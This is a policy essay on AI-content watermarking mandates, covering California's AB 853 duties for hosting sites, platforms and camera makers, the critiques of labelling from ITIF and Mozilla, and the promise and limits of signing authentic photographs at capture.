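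California has therefore extended its rules to sites that host generative AI systems. From January 1, 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required marks, under AB 853, the California Legislature's amending bill. The SEC eventually took a similar approach to small-company shares by regulating the brokers that thousands of companies all needed. Rijsbosch and colleagues had also suggested that Hugging Face could enforce marking for the models it hosts.

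The rule could affect casual users, who mostly take what they find on a well-known site. But the word "knowingly" gives a site a reason not to look too closely, and people can post the same file on a site abroad. It is also unclear what a site should test. An image model may add a watermark only when it runs with its developer's software. If the site tests the model only with that software, the model could pass and still produce unmarked images when users run it with other software.

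The United States has no federal watermarking requirement, according to CEPA, a policy institute, though several states have acted. Senator Schatz introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require disclosures nationwide. A national law would reach more companies than California's, but it would have the same trouble with models that people have already downloaded.

### Marking the careless and missing the determined

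Critics see open models as a reason to give up on mandates. Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, a paper for the American think tank ITIF, that mandatory labels are neither reasonable nor effective. They say most AI output is harmless, so a mandate mainly burdens people who have done nothing wrong, while people who want to deceive can use a tool that leaves no mark. They would prefer governments to work on trust in all digital content rather than single out AI.

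*In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, similarly rates visible labels poorly because bad actors can easily get around them. It adds that a label may do little about harm that has already happened.

Supporters of marking can accept all this and still argue that most people never change a default setting. Marking everything the popular generators produce would help platforms label ordinary AI pictures and help researchers estimate how many there are. Rijsbosch and colleagues find it reassuring that the largest providers already have protections, but expect it to be extremely difficult to protect society from people with malicious intent.

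Much of the disagreement is about how many misleading AI pictures come from people who make no effort to hide that AI made them. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 misleading AI pictures. If 700 come from people who use whatever app is on their phone, and 80 percent of those pictures keep a readable mark, the platform can label 560. If only 200 come from such people, it can label 160. In both cases it misses the pictures from people who deliberately chose an unmarked tool.

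The first mix seems plausible for a false picture of a flood, which someone may make as a joke and thousands may then share believing it is real. The second seems more likely for fraud, where each success earns money and the fraudster has time to choose a tool. A lawmaker could reasonably support a mandate to address false pictures like this one while expecting it to do almost nothing about fraud.

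The strength of the critics' objection about burdens also depends on the kind of mark. A visible label can make people trust an honest creator somewhat less and perhaps reduce likes by a few percent. A hidden mark has very little effect on most honest users unless a reader misinterprets it. So the objection is strongest against rules that put a visible label on everything. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that such labels could also draw users to providers that don't comply. The website owners who charged for unlabeled pictures seem to have already recognized this demand.

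### Signing what is real

If unmarked AI content is unavoidable, governments could instead help people prove that their own material is authentic. A camera or phone can sign each photograph at capture with a key stored in the device, so the file carries a signed record of which device took the photograph. This approach doesn't require AI developers to cooperate. Someone who makes a convincing picture of a burning building with an unmarked image generator would still need a valid key to produce a camera maker's signature.

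California's amended Act will also require makers of cameras and other recording devices to embed such records by default in devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it, including the name of the device or AI system and any digital signature. They must let users see the data instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). This would fix one of the main weaknesses of metadata, at least on the platforms the law covers.

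A news agency that signs its photographs can immediately show that they came from a particular camera, even if nobody else signs theirs. But the absence of a signature will mean little for years. Suppose a platform has 500 genuine photographs and 500 AI pictures, and cameras signed 100 of the genuine ones. Of the 900 unsigned pictures, 44 percent are genuine, so a viewer who distrusts every unsigned picture will often be wrong. If cameras had signed 450, only 9 percent of the unsigned pictures would be genuine, and it would be reasonable to distrust them.

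Getting from the first situation to the second will take a long time. If people replaced a random quarter of their cameras and phones each year, and every new one signed its pictures, 90 percent of devices would sign pictures after about eight years, or around 2036 if we count from 2028.

By then the remaining unsigned photographs would look suspicious, including those from people who can't afford a new phone. Some people will have good reasons to leave the record off. A witness who films police violence may not want the file to help anyone identify the phone. Old family pictures and archival photographs will never have signatures from the cameras that took them.

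A signature also doesn't verify what was in front of the lens. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing an AI picture. Anyone can also post a genuine signed photograph with a false caption. Many phones use AI to sharpen or brighten a picture as they take it, so the maker has to decide how much of this editing a picture can have and still count as a photograph.

A camera can sign a photo as it is taken, but text has no equivalent. A word processor could record and sign every keystroke, but a person could still type out a chatbot's answer, and few writers would want a company to keep such a record. Readers can use a signature to confirm that a newspaper published an article, but not to tell whether a person or an open-weight model on the reporter's laptop wrote it.
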